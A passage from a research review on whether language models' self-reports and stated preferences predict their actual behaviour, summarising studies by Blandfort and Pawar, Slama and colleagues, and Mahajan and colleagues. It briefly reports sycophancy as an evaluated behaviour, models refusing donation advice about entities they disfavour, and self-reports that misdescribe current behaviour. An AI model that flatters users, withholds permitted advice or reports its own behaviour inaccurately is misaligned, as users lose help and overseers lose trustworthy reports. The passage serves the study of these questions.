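| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 4 points |

Predictions improved for every model after training, but Qwen's fitted its behaviour before training better than its behaviour afterwards. Scoring Qwen against the record it had learned from would therefore overstate how well it predicts its current behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say that the trained Llama also partly describes its earlier behaviour, but its predictions fit its new behaviour much better. This may be because learning to state a rate also moved Llama's answers towards that rate, since the same weights produce the stated rate and the answers.

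Further training may not make the reports correct. A model that answers yes 60% of the time might learn to report "60" but answer yes 75% of the time after the training. If the researchers then retrain the original model with "75" as the correct report, it may end up answering yes at some other rate. The reports are correct only at what the paper calls a fixed point, where a model trained on a record of certain behaviour then behaves that way. Gemma nearly reached one after a single round of training, because its behaviour hardly changed.

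The training carried over poorly to the main evaluations. Gemma's self-reports on DiscrimEval improved by 0.41, but training also made Gemma more like the other models, so their behaviour became a better predictor of Gemma's, by 0.12. The remaining 0.29 might be specific to Gemma. Self-reports on sycophancy and exam accuracy did not improve consistently across the four models.

Training models to predict single answers didn't help them predict rates much either. With Binder and colleagues' method, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reported rates and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Qwen3-30B improved from 34.2% to 70.2% on single answers, and from 0.13 to 0.20 on rates.

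Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is because a model computes its next answer in the same forward pass where it has to predict that answer, so training only has to connect the prediction to information already there. A rate across many situations isn't present in any one forward pass. The model would have to learn it as a fact about a topic, which wouldn't help with other topics. They haven't tested this explanation. One test they propose is to train a probe to find a model's rates in its activations.

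### When stated preferences do predict behaviour

Other work finds a much closer match between what models say and what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which entity they preferred in every pair from a list of 72, and used the answers to rank the entities for each model. In separate conversations, they asked each model which of two entities a user should donate to.

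The two rankings were nearly the same, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated. When the models divided \$100,000 between 36 of the entities, the amounts also followed their preferences (correlations of 0.80 to 0.91). The models more often refused to give donation advice about entities they preferred less.

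The link was much weaker when the models answered questions about a short text. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers would earn money for one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. For the model with the strongest link, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks using software tools, the researchers found no effect, though they had too little data to detect a small one.

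These findings don't contradict the weak self-reports in the other study, because the models were asked for a preference rather than a prediction. Asking a model which charity it prefers is very close to asking which one it recommends. The models were also told that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged them to use their own preferences. And they had to choose between two options rather than give a number. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models in which of two situations they were more likely to act in a certain way, the correlation with behaviour was 0.22, compared with 0.04 for stated rates.

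Slama and colleagues also didn't test whether one model's preferences predict another's advice. If every model prefers a children's hospital to a tobacco lobby, any model's preferences could predict what the others will recommend. The study's results show that a model's preferences are consistent with its advice, but not that those preferences are specific to that model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used different tests and reports a gap between preferences and behaviour across a range of recent models, though it left out the latest ones because of cost.

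### How the answer options change the result

The size of the gap between stated and observed preferences also depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then inferred a second ranking of these values from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

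When the models had to choose one side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the match between the two value rankings varied widely. For LLaMA-3.1-405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, but not to the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues ignored these neutral answers when ranking the values. A model with no preference between privacy and creativity may choose one arbitrarily if it has to, so removing such choices leaves a ranking based on its stronger preferences.

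When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some models almost never chose a side, which left few comparisons for ranking their values. With 16 values there are 120 pairs, so a model that gives a neutral answer to 90% of them leaves only 12 comparisons. A model with a low correlation in this version may have no fixed order of priorities, or its priorities may depend on the situation, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that it acts against its stated values.

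Question wording also mattered in Blandfort and Pawar's study, where rewriting the descriptions in the third person lowered the correlation from 0.19 to 0.06 for predictions about AI agents in general. Comparing scores on two kinds of question is therefore more informative than either score alone, provided that both kinds use the same description and answer options.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking of values into its instructions for the dilemmas. A few models then made choices that matched the ranking somewhat better, but many did worse, including all the Claude models they tested.
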